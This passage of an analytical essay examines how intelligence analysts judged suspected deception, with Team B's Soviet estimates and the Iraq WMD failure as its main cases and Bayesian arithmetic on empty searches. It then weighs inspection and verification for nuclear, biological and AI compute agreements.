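One of the panel's ten papers on Soviet weapons dealt with anti-submarine warfare. The United States kept part of its nuclear force on submarines because an enemy couldn't destroy them in a surprise attack without finding them first. Navies find submarines mainly by sound, but Soviet scientists were also working on non-acoustic methods, which rely on a submarine's magnetic effect or the traces it leaves in the water. The United States did little work of this kind.

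The official estimates since 1971 had described a vigorous Soviet anti-submarine research effort that had high priority in naval planning. They put Soviet spending on anti-submarine warfare, excluding research, at about 3 percent of the military and space budget. They described American knowledge of the research as seriously deficient. Yet they predicted that the Soviet Union would be unable to find American missile submarines in the open ocean on a large scale, and the 1975 estimate gave it "little potential" for success over the next ten years.

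Team B reasonably objected to this forecast, since analysts who knew so little about a research program had no basis for near certainty about its results a decade ahead. But the panel also assumed that neutralizing the submarines was one of the Soviet Union's highest priorities, and wrote that any other finding would be "totally uncharacteristic of the Soviets". It traced a major Soviet commitment to non-acoustic research back to the mid-1960s and noted that spending had grown since. Given this effort, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems, with more to come.

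American analysts could have explained the absence of signs of a deployed Soviet detector in at least two other ways. The problem might have been too hard to solve despite years of spending, or a promising method might still have been in the laboratory. Team B didn't compare these possibilities with its own. The absence could favor a deployed system only if American observers were less likely to see signs of one when the Soviet navy was using it than when it was not. But deployment tends to make signs more likely, because a navy has to fit a new detector to ships or aircraft, train crews and hold exercises. If concealment were perfect, observers would be equally unlikely to see signs in either case, and the absence would be no evidence for either.

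The panel said its claim "could be" true, called for neutral scientists to review the evidence, and concluded only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. That conclusion was reasonable, and American ignorance alone was enough to support it. Inferring a detector from the lack of evidence for one would be a mistake even if the Soviet navy did have one at sea in 1976, because the lack of evidence could not show that it existed.

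Team B also interpreted both caution and risk-taking by the Soviets as support for its theory of Soviet ambition. It attributed caution to a realistic view that the balance of power was still unfavorable, and it read risk-taking in the Middle East and Angola as a sign of growing confidence. Official analysts had concluded that Moscow was dissatisfied with its own missile defenses, but Team B argued that the 1972 treaty limiting such defenses could show how highly Moscow rated the American ones. Either reading is possible, but Team B's overall theory ruled out so little that hardly any Soviet action could have counted against it.

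The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticized the design of the experiment. It found that Team B represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of its effort attacking much earlier estimates, although the advisory board and the director of central intelligence had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. But the committee also concluded that the official estimates of Soviet capabilities and objectives still needed improvement in important respects.

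### Iraq, 2002–03

In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program, had resumed making chemical weapons, possessed biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found none of this. Pollack (2016) recalled in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that much of the world had expected large stocks to turn up. Other major intelligence services had made the same mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Corrects Itself on Arms* (2005) reported that the CIA eventually concluded Iraq had given up its chemical weapons programs in 1991.

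President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, to explain the error. Its *Case Study* criticizes how analysts' suspicion of Iraq "hardened into a presumption" over the decade after the 1991 Gulf War. Analysts began to ask for proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some took contrary information as evidence that Iraq was still hiding them. The study doesn't fault analysts for their original suspicion, as Iraq had used chemical weapons, obstructed United Nations inspectors and never accounted for stocks it had once declared. Before the war, Iraq had also hidden a nuclear program far larger than any intelligence service had thought.

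US intelligence agencies changed their judgment of Iraq's nuclear program without much new evidence. In October 1997 their joint committee on nuclear matters estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. The committee accurately reported that it had "no firm evidence" that Iraq had restarted work, but that it could not tell whether the five to seven years had already begun. Five years later most agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that the program was under way again, relying mainly on a purchase of aluminum tubes.

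Most agencies believed that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, because the tubes could be used in them and Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. Iraq said the tubes were for conventional rockets. Analysts called this a "cover story", although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy doubted that the tubes suited centrifuges (National Security Archive, 2013). After the war, American investigators found that rockets were the best explanation.

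Iraq would have claimed that the tubes were for rockets whether or not this was true, so the claim had a likelihood ratio of about one and should not have changed the analysts' estimate. Calling it a cover story treated it as evidence of guilt. The tubes' match with the declared rockets was far more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that rocket tubes would match in this way 90 percent of the time and centrifuge tubes 20 percent of the time, since Iraq might have picked the design as a disguise. The likelihood ratio for centrifuges is then 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. An analyst who began 80 percent sure of centrifuges would have ended about 47 percent sure, so even with a generous allowance for trickery, the match should have left the question open.

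### How Iraq's honesty came to look like deception

In January 2006 the CIA completed *Misreading Intentions*, its own study of the failure. The National Security Archive (2012), a research library at George Washington University, requested the study after seeing it mentioned in a footnote and waited almost six years for a censored copy. The uncensored passages describe a sequence in which both sides made things worse.

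United Nations inspections after the 1991 war were more intrusive than Iraq had expected. Its leaders seem to have panicked. They secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the evidence that it had existed, so Iraq could no longer prove that the items were gone. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a central figure in the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq's leaders feared that he would reveal more, decided that large-scale deception could not continue, and began to disclose. According to passages that Time published, American analysts saw these "clumsy but genuine" moves toward openness as confirming that Iraq was able and willing to hide evidence.

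Each new Iraqi disclosure proved that earlier statements had been false, which strengthened the belief that more was hidden. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?* draws on the same document to describe how Iraqi leaders reacted. When their disclosures brought more scrutiny, they became surer that the inspections were political and would never bring an end to sanctions, so they had less reason to cooperate.

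| What analysts observed | How they understood it | What later reviews found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq could not account for old stocks | Iraq had hidden them | Iraq had destroyed much of the material and the records in secret |
| Iraq disclosed more after 1995 | Iraq had lied well and was probably still lying | Most of what Iraq claimed by then was accurate |
| Iraq called the aluminum tubes rocket parts | A cover story for centrifuges | Iraq most likely wanted them for rockets |
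| Iraq obstructed inspectors | It was protecting weapons | It was protecting its security, its status and its reputation for strength |

The last row is a problem for both sides of the argument because Iraq really was deceiving. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer after his capture that he had been deceptive about his weapons partly out of fear of Iran. As a prisoner, he had reasons to shade his account, but the CIA study reached a similar view: "Deceptions were perpetrated and detected, but the reasons for those deceptions were misread." Analysts correctly concluded that Iraq was deceiving them, but they did not ask often enough whether it might be doing so to look stronger than it was.

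Suspicion of Iraq also made analysts less critical of sources who accused it. Nearly all the intelligence on mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. The Defense Department staff who handled his reports had not checked him properly, and according to the WMD Commission, CIA analysts gave the reports too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. The 2002 estimate, and then Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, used information from another source whom American intelligence had already identified as a fabricator. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles that analysts prepare each morning, frequently covered the same subject, which gave an impression of mounting confirmation even when all the articles relied on one source.

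Political pressure is the main rival explanation. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* compared the CIA's draft of a public paper on Iraq with the published version and found that every change strengthened the charges. Robb and Silberman's commission found no evidence that pressure had altered analysts' judgments. Both findings can be right, because the first concerns what officials told the public and the second concerns what analysts concluded in secret. Pressure may well have hidden doubts from the public, but it cannot explain why Iraq's disclosures were already deepening suspicion in the 1990s.

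The experience changed the agencies' next major judgment of this kind. In 2007 they concluded, against their own long-held assumptions, that Iran had stopped a nuclear weapons effort in the fall of 2003. Bruce Riedel, a 30-year CIA veteran, told the Monitor that Iraq had produced a different mindset. Some people outside the agencies still treated concealment as evidence of a weapons program. In 2012 Iran refused inspectors access to Parchin, a suspect military site, and landscaped it extensively. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group observed that Western politicians took the cleaning as evidence of a current weapons program, when Iran could equally have been removing traces of an old one.

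### What an empty search is worth

Both episodes turned on what to conclude when a search finds nothing, and Bayes' rule gives the answer in numbers. Let p be the chance of a covert program before the search, h the chance that the search finds a program that exists, and f the chance that it reports one that does not. After a search that finds nothing,

chance of a program = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

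Suppose p and f are both 10 percent. If the search would find a real program 60 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.81), or about 4.7 percent. If the search would find one only 15 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.81), or about 9.5 percent. The third row of the table describes a strange search that reports a program less often when one exists than when none does.

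| Chance that the search finds a real program | Chance of a program if the search finds nothing | Chance of a program if the search reports one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7% | 40% |
| 15% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 5% |

Finding nothing raises the chance of a program only in the third row, where h is smaller than f, and then only slightly. If the owner could hide so well that the search never found a real program, an empty result would raise the chance from 10 percent to 11 percent at most. Inferring that the Soviets had deployed a detector from the failure to find one, as Team B did, therefore required an odd assumption about Soviet concealment. Even with that assumption, the failure to find a detector could have added almost no evidence that one was deployed.

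A firm prior belief causes a separate problem. An analyst who starts 95 percent sure of a covert program and runs the better of the two searches, which finds a real program 60 percent of the time, should still be about 89 percent sure after finding nothing. The remedy is to search again by independent routes and update on each result. An analyst who explains each empty result as good concealment treats it as no evidence either way, stays at 95 percent however many searches find nothing, and may not notice that further searching has become pointless.

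The absence of something an honest program would normally produce can be strong evidence of concealment. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, a previously active field, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, which they were. Suppose that 90 percent of honest programs in a field publish and only 30 percent of covert ones do. Missing papers are then 7 times as likely from a covert program as from an honest one (0.70 / 0.10), which raises a 10 percent probability that a program is covert to about 44 percent.

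DeepSeek's V3 paper described the company's chips, but its V4 paper does not. How strongly that omission suggests smuggled chips depends on how often companies with nothing to hide also stop describing their hardware. If 60 percent of them do, and 80 percent of companies with smuggled chips do, the omission is only about 1.3 times as likely from a company with smuggled chips, and a 10 percent suspicion rises to about 13 percent. These percentages are invented, but an analyst could estimate the first by reading other companies' papers. Analysts have to do this kind of counting to use silence as evidence, and neither Team B nor the Iraq analysts did.

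### Experiments on analysts and on lie detection

Experiments can test whether a structured method protects analysts from these errors. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, a 2019 article by Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel, tested Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 intelligence analysts. The experimenters randomly assigned the analysts to use the procedure or work without it on a problem whose correct probabilities they knew. The analysts trained in the procedure did not follow all its steps. The study found mixed evidence that the procedure reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for a belief one already holds, and signs that it could make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

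This is a serious result for defenders of deception analysis, since Heuer designed the procedure partly in response to the Nosenko case, a dispute over deception. But it is limited as evidence about deception, because the sample was small, the task was short, and no opponent was feeding the analysts false evidence. Heuer's procedure should matter most when someone has arranged the evidence to support a false conclusion, because it makes analysts ask which items would look the same under another explanation. But analysts who skip steps in a short exercise are unlikely to follow all of them under the pressure of a real crisis.

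*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study co-written by James Bruce, the former CIA deception analyst, reached a milder conclusion. It found that the agencies had trained people in such techniques but had made little effort to learn whether they worked. In a small pilot review, intelligence papers that used the techniques considered a wider range of possible outcomes than papers that did not. That helps when analysts might otherwise overlook a possibility, as they did with India in 1998. But a paper can consider more outcomes and still judge the wrong one most likely. The 2002 estimate on Iraq failed mainly because of how analysts weighed the evidence.

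Neither study tested the four deception checklists. *A Holistic, Risk, and Futures Based Approach to Deception*, a doctoral thesis by Reid (2016), suggests that direct evidence is scarce partly because research on military deception has concentrated on how to plan deceptions and has rarely examined how to counter them. Reid checked his model of detection by interviewing 19 specialists. Their experience is useful for deciding what to include, but it cannot show how many deceptions a method would catch or how many honest parties it would accuse. A proper test would give analysts cases with and without deception, randomly assign half the analysts to use the checklists, and count missed deceptions and false accusations. Whaley's collection could supply some of the cases, because it includes battles with and without known deception.

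Psychologists know far more about how well people detect lies face to face. In their 2006 article *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents covering more than 24,000 judges, who had to decide without special aids whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 47 percent of the lies but also called 39 percent of the true statements lies. On the scale of skill that McClelland describes, this is a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 1.7 for the agency in the earlier example.

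When people detect lies this poorly, the result of suspicion depends almost entirely on how common lying is. The American psychologist Timothy Levine has argued that people believe others by default, and that this serves them well because most statements are honest. Bond and DePaulo's averages imply that if one statement in ten is a lie, a judge with average skill is right about 60 percent of the time, while someone who believes everything is right 90 percent of the time. A statement the judge calls a lie has only about a 12 percent chance of being one, up from 10 percent before the judgment. If nine statements in ten are lies, the judge is right 48 percent of the time and the person who believes everything only 10 percent.

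The 54 percent figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of satellite analysts, who compare several channels over months and don't have to read a stranger's face. It applies more closely to an assessor who interviews a company's executives and tries to judge their sincerity. How common lying is affects the results of every method, including the checklists. Levine and his colleagues also asked people how they had discovered lies in their own lives. Most had relied on information from other people, physical evidence or a later confession, and few on how the liar behaved at the time. Whaley and Busby's advice to look for mismatches across channels fits this finding, as does the proposal to rely on inspection.

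### The defenders' reply

Defenders of deception analysis answer that analysts who don't look for deception miss it. American analysts reported Soviet exercises as genuine in 1968, and they gave no warning of India's tests in 1998. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they hadn't detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. The WMD Commission described their surprise when they learned how close Iraq had come. By the same arithmetic that counts against Team B, they were wrong to be reassured when they found nothing, because their methods were unlikely to find the program, as in the 15 percent row of the table.

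The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B on similar grounds. It credits the panel with exposing mirror-imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders think as one's own leaders do, and holds that some of the same faults still affect American assessments. David Jeremiah's review of the 1998 surprise supports this point, since it found that analysts had judged Indian leaders by American priorities. Team B could therefore be right about a common weakness in the official estimates and still reason badly about submarines. But mirror-imaging can also make an opponent look more dangerous. The CIA's study of Iraq found that analysts had failed to see the matter as Saddam Hussein's government saw it. In that case, a better understanding of the opponent would have lowered the estimate of the threat.

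Defenders can also argue that analysts failed to apply the methods to Iraq. Honest answers to the MOSES questions about Curveball would have removed most of the case for mobile laboratories, and the aluminum tube evidence would have done badly under EVE.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because the other half of the checklists would have led analysts toward the error. In 2002 Iraq had an apparent motive to hide weapons, the means to do so, channels it could influence and a long record of deceiving inspectors. Analysts could have answered every MOM and POP question accurately and scored Iraq as a likely deceiver on nearly all of them. The CIA's retrospective, as Time quoted it, describes this effect as a "liability" of intelligence analysis: once a party has proved to be an effective deceiver, that knowledge weighs heavily in later judgments. The full set of checklists would have helped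 only if analysts had let the weakness of the evidence under MOSES and EVE outweigh their strong suspicion under MOM and POP.

Both sides argue from well-known failures. A missed deception becomes known when the surprise arrives, and a false alarm when it leads to a war or an inquiry, but nobody counts the suspicions that analysts rightly dropped or the deceptions that were never discovered. Critics have used the analysts' own documents to show how people who suspect deception can explain away evidence that should weaken their suspicion. They haven't shown that analysts who ignore deception make fewer mistakes overall, and the misses of 1968, 1990 and 1998 make that unlikely. Defenders have shown that such misses happen and can be serious, but they haven't measured how often their methods accuse an honest party. An assessor would need to know that before using the methods on a company or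 government whose cooperation it wants to keep.

The Iraq case suggests a simple safeguard, which is to ask the same questions about the accuser as about the accused. The allegation that DeepSeek used banned chips may be true, but the public case for it relies largely on unnamed sources, including an official of a rival government. An assessor who asks about DeepSeek's motives, channels and record should also ask whether those sources had direct access to the facts and whether the separate reports trace back to one person.

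## The case for inspection and verification in place of suspicion

American analysts disagreed in 2002 about whether Iraq wanted its aluminum tubes for centrifuges. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November after four years away. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program in three months of inspections, and that Iraq had probably wanted the tubes for rockets. Both findings were right, but the invasion began less than two weeks after he spoke.

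Supporters of verification want assessors to rely on evidence instead of estimating how likely an opponent is to lie. They would negotiate rules under which each party makes specific claims and lets outsiders test them, so that rivals could rely on the rules without trusting each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that strong verification is crucial whether governments choose to "trust but verify" or to "distrust and verify".

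### How a declaration gives inspectors something to test

Nuclear inspections start from a declaration, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes. States that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must report how much nuclear material they hold and where. IAEA inspectors then visit those places, count and weigh the material, take samples and install cameras.

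In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors measured the americium in samples from the site. Plutonium slowly produces americium as it decays, so the amount shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples gave several dates, which meant that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. In Whaley's terms, the americium was an incongruity in North Korea's story, and inspectors found it without having to guess at the country's motives. The discovery didn't stop the program. The diplomacy that followed failed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

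Inspectors can test a long declaration without checking every item. If an owner has falsified a share f of the entries and inspectors pick n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose a data center keeps a log of its computing jobs and has falsified 10 percent of them. Inspectors who re-ran 22 randomly chosen jobs would have a 90 percent chance of finding a false one. If only 1 percent were false, they would need to re-run about 230. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive nuclear material. But inspectors can sample only what has been declared, so they would never select an undeclared building.

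A duty to declare also makes silence more informative than it was in DeepSeek's V4 paper. If a treaty required every developer to list its chips, nearly all honest developers would do so, and a blank entry would be strong evidence of concealment. The IAEA can report a state simply because it cannot verify the state's compliance, but according to Baker, it seems to do so only when it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

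### What inspectors could check in an AI program

AI proposals divide the work similarly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) separates declared from undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, verifiers would check that a model came from the training process its owner describes and that its test results are genuine. To detect undeclared uses, they would check that operators of known data centers can account for all their computing and that nobody is running a hidden data center.

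Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods for catching unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers.

| Method | What it could reveal | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Large undeclared data centers or chip factories, from their appearance and heat | None |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites or forbidden training | None from the suspected state |
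| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of a large group of chips | None |
| Customs data | More chip imports than declared sites need | None |
| Financial intelligence | Unusual purchases of AI hardware | None |
| Data center inspections | A site's true size, and whether its hardware follows the rules | The inspected state's consent |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes, and of what type | The inspected state's consent |
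| Developer inspections | Forbidden training, from interviews, records and code | The inspected state's consent |
| Chip location tracking | Chips that have left their declared site | Rules for chip makers |
| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of a chip | Rules for chip makers |

Methods that need no cooperation work best on large targets. Energy monitoring has a precedent in economics, where researchers have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that officials exaggerated the growth. But rough power readings may reveal only large violations, and a determined owner could disguise a site or spread the work across several smaller ones. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods so that some cover the gaps in others.

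Baker and colleagues develop this idea into six layers of verification. Three use hardware, with security features built into AI chips to record what the chips do, external taps to capture the data passing between chips, and external sensors to measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The layers that rely on people could start soon, although their success depends on how loyal an owner's staff are and how well those staff lie. Skilled violators could probably get around the hardware layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

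Verification layers help most when they are independent. If each of six independent layers had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it about 88 percent of the time. Taps and sensors at known data centers would record nothing at a secret one, so unless verifiers also track chips from the factory, only the three human layers could detect it, and the chance of detection would fall to about 66 percent.

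Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in, but that most of the technical methods need years of research. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make advanced chips and because developers may learn to train one model across many sites. They also discuss how to confirm that the model an assessor tests is the model its owner uses. Such a check would catch a company that submitted a weakened copy, but not one that kept a separate, stronger model to itself.

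Methods for checking declared work are the best-developed part of the field. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The owner would later have to show that its declared jobs match the recorded traffic. The method does not cover compute that the owner never declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with limits on research itself, including some aimed at covert projects.

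*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that the proposals concentrate on stopping violations at monitored sites and give less attention to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become impractical first as algorithms improve and dangerous work needs fewer chips. How much hardware could stay hidden today is disputed, but if monitors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to find the chips already hidden when the agreement began.

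*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could verify many kinds of agreement now, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
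| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that governments could verify now are mostly about cooperation, in which a party has less reason to hide anything. A rule on data center computing would do the most to expose a covert program, but it would take years of work before governments could verify it. The forecast of five years may also be too long, since the field changes within months.

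### What arms control inspectors have found and missed

Nuclear inspectors have done well at declared sites but badly at finding undeclared ones. Baker counts Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria as states that built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones, and standard inspections detected none of them. All four programs were exposed or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

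After Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light in 1991, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places and take samples at almost any location. According to Baker, this stronger system has no known major failure, but few states have tested it. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program under it. Inspectors sampled three suspected sites there and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. At least some of the searches followed tips from governments.

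The network that monitors for nuclear tests has a better record, having detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Distant sensors can detect an explosion because it shakes the ground and can release radioactive particles, whereas the heat and power demand from training an AI model resemble those of any other large computing job. All these records leave out any program that stayed secret. Baker thinks there are few of those, partly because states build nuclear weapons to deter others and so usually want others to know about them. A company with an unreleased AI model may have no such reason to reveal it.

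### Iraq's nuclear program before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections. Its main nuclear site was Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad where it kept fuel for its reactors. Inspectors came about twice a year to check that the declared fuel was there. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor under construction at Tuwaitha, and Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium.

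Iraq's secret effort relied mainly on calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used them in the Second World War and then given them up as inefficient, so foreign analysts did not expect anyone to choose them. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit, and Iraq built a larger plant at Tarmiya. In August 1990 a senior IAEA official praised Iraq's cooperation.

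The praise was accurate about the fuel, which Iraq had left alone because the inspectors were counting it. That same month, after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered a crash program to build a single bomb from the fuel, but the war stopped the work. Baker writes that no state has attempted to divert a significant amount of material from an inspected site, but the crash program shows that at least one state planned to when it was in a hurry.

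After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programs and gave inspectors much wider access. Iraq's early declarations omitted its uranium enrichment work. In June 1991 American officials learned about the calutrons used for enrichment from an Iraqi engineer who had defected, and satellite pictures showed unusual equipment at military sites. Iraq turned inspectors away from one base. At another, near Fallujah, some inspectors climbed a water tower and photographed trucks carrying calutron parts out of the back gate while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment program in early July.

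Inspectors had visited Tuwaitha for years, but they checked only declared material. Clean findings were about as likely with a secret program next door as without one, so the findings should not have reassured anyone about the rest of Iraq. Once the inspectors could go where the evidence pointed, they exposed the program within weeks, though they needed the defector and the satellite pictures to know where to go.

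### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development and production of biological weapons but set up no inspections. A government that suspected a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Although the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, it was expanding its biological weapons work at the time, largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

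In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The following year American officials publicly questioned whether the outbreak had come from a weapons plant. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, and they sent doctors abroad to present the medical evidence. Some respected American scientists found this account plausible.

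Someone with access could have tested the meat story. Victims of bad meat should have had a supplier in common, while victims of a laboratory leak should have been downwind on the day the spores escaped. American and Russian scientists could check this only in the early 1990s, when they interviewed families and compared the results with old weather records. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line.

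By then the program had come to light. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Britain and the United States privately pressed the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied any weapons work, but the visitors left convinced that it had taken place. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

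Analysts who suspected a violation in 1980 were right, which supports looking for deception. But they could not prove it without access, and the program ran for another decade. Inspections might not have settled the matter quickly either. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, so inspectors in a working factory may see nothing clearly illegal. AI data centers pose a similar problem, because the same chips can run a permitted commercial job one week and a forbidden one the next.

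Defectors had a large part in exposing both programs, which supports giving whistleblowers an important role in any AI agreement. Informants can also invent claims, as Curveball did, and inspectors are useful partly because they can check those claims. In February 2003 UN inspectors visited a site that Curveball had described and found nothing to support his account.

### Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets

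Governments accept inspection less often than its usefulness would suggest. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that access that shows whether a state is keeping an agreement may also show a rival where the state is weak. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

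They express the need for transparency as a condition on a state that is tempted to arm in secret:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined gain from keeping the agreement rather than letting it collapse, G is the cheater's gain from getting new weapons rather than getting caught, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is how much the state values the next period relative to this one. The left side is the most a cheater stands to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

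For illustration, let S be 2, G be 5, k be 0.1 and δ be 0.9. If a secret effort has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need to detect about 31 percent of unfinished efforts to deter it. If the chance is 40 percent, they need to detect about 91 percent. Better AI algorithms could therefore make an existing inspection system inadequate even if inspectors worked as well as before, because a covert program could reach its goal sooner.

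The other limit is the most access that the inspected state can safely allow. If this is less than the monitors need, no agreement is possible. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because the ships were so large that spies could easily see them being built. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

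Coe and Vaynman give a similar account of Iraq in the 1990s. To confirm that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing weapons programs. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had a strong reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide.

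Honest parties may also refuse inspection, which weakens the argument that a refusal is informative. An AI company might be protecting its trade secrets, and a government might be using the same data center for intelligence work. Before drawing conclusions from a refusal, assessors would need to offer access that exposes little beyond what they are trying to verify.

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles while protecting each side's secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them at its own weapons plants. The eventual treaty allowed permanent monitoring at only one missile factory in each country. The United States used a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Several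 proposals for verifying AI programs aim to do the same, for example by re-running declared computing jobs in a small data center that both sides have checked.

Daley doubts that such methods will settle the matter. Even limited data on chip use could show a rival how fast a state can mobilize its computing power, and better analysis will extract more from old records. States that feared this would share less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and increase the demand for access. How much doubt governments accept is also a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. No technical measurement could have determined the right number. They settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

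### Judging AI programs before inspections exist

The most practical objection is that assessors have to reach judgments now, and recent AI agreements give them little to inspect. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was not yet operating in mid-November, and the two governments were planning to discuss how to share methods for testing advanced systems.

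Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither government explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the available verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries can agree on arrangements.

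Supporters of verification reply that partial access still leaves less room for deception. Partial access works best against exaggeration, because inspectors can ask a company to demonstrate a capability it claims. It also sets a lower limit on what an owner has. If inspectors count 20,000 chips in one building, the owner can no longer claim to have only 5,000. If an institute tests a released model and finds that it can break into computer networks, the developer cannot credibly say that its systems lack the skill.

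Inspectors with partial access cannot put an upper limit on a program's size or capability, which matters most when the owner is hiding or playing down the program. Counting twenty thousand chips in one building does not show how many are in the next, and tests of a released model do not measure an unreleased one. An owner who chooses what to open can even use access to reassure, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha. The IAEA now limits its conclusions to match its access, so in states that have not accepted the Additional Protocol, it reports on the declared material and draws no conclusion about whether secret facilities exist.

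## Which way governments and companies have reason to mislead

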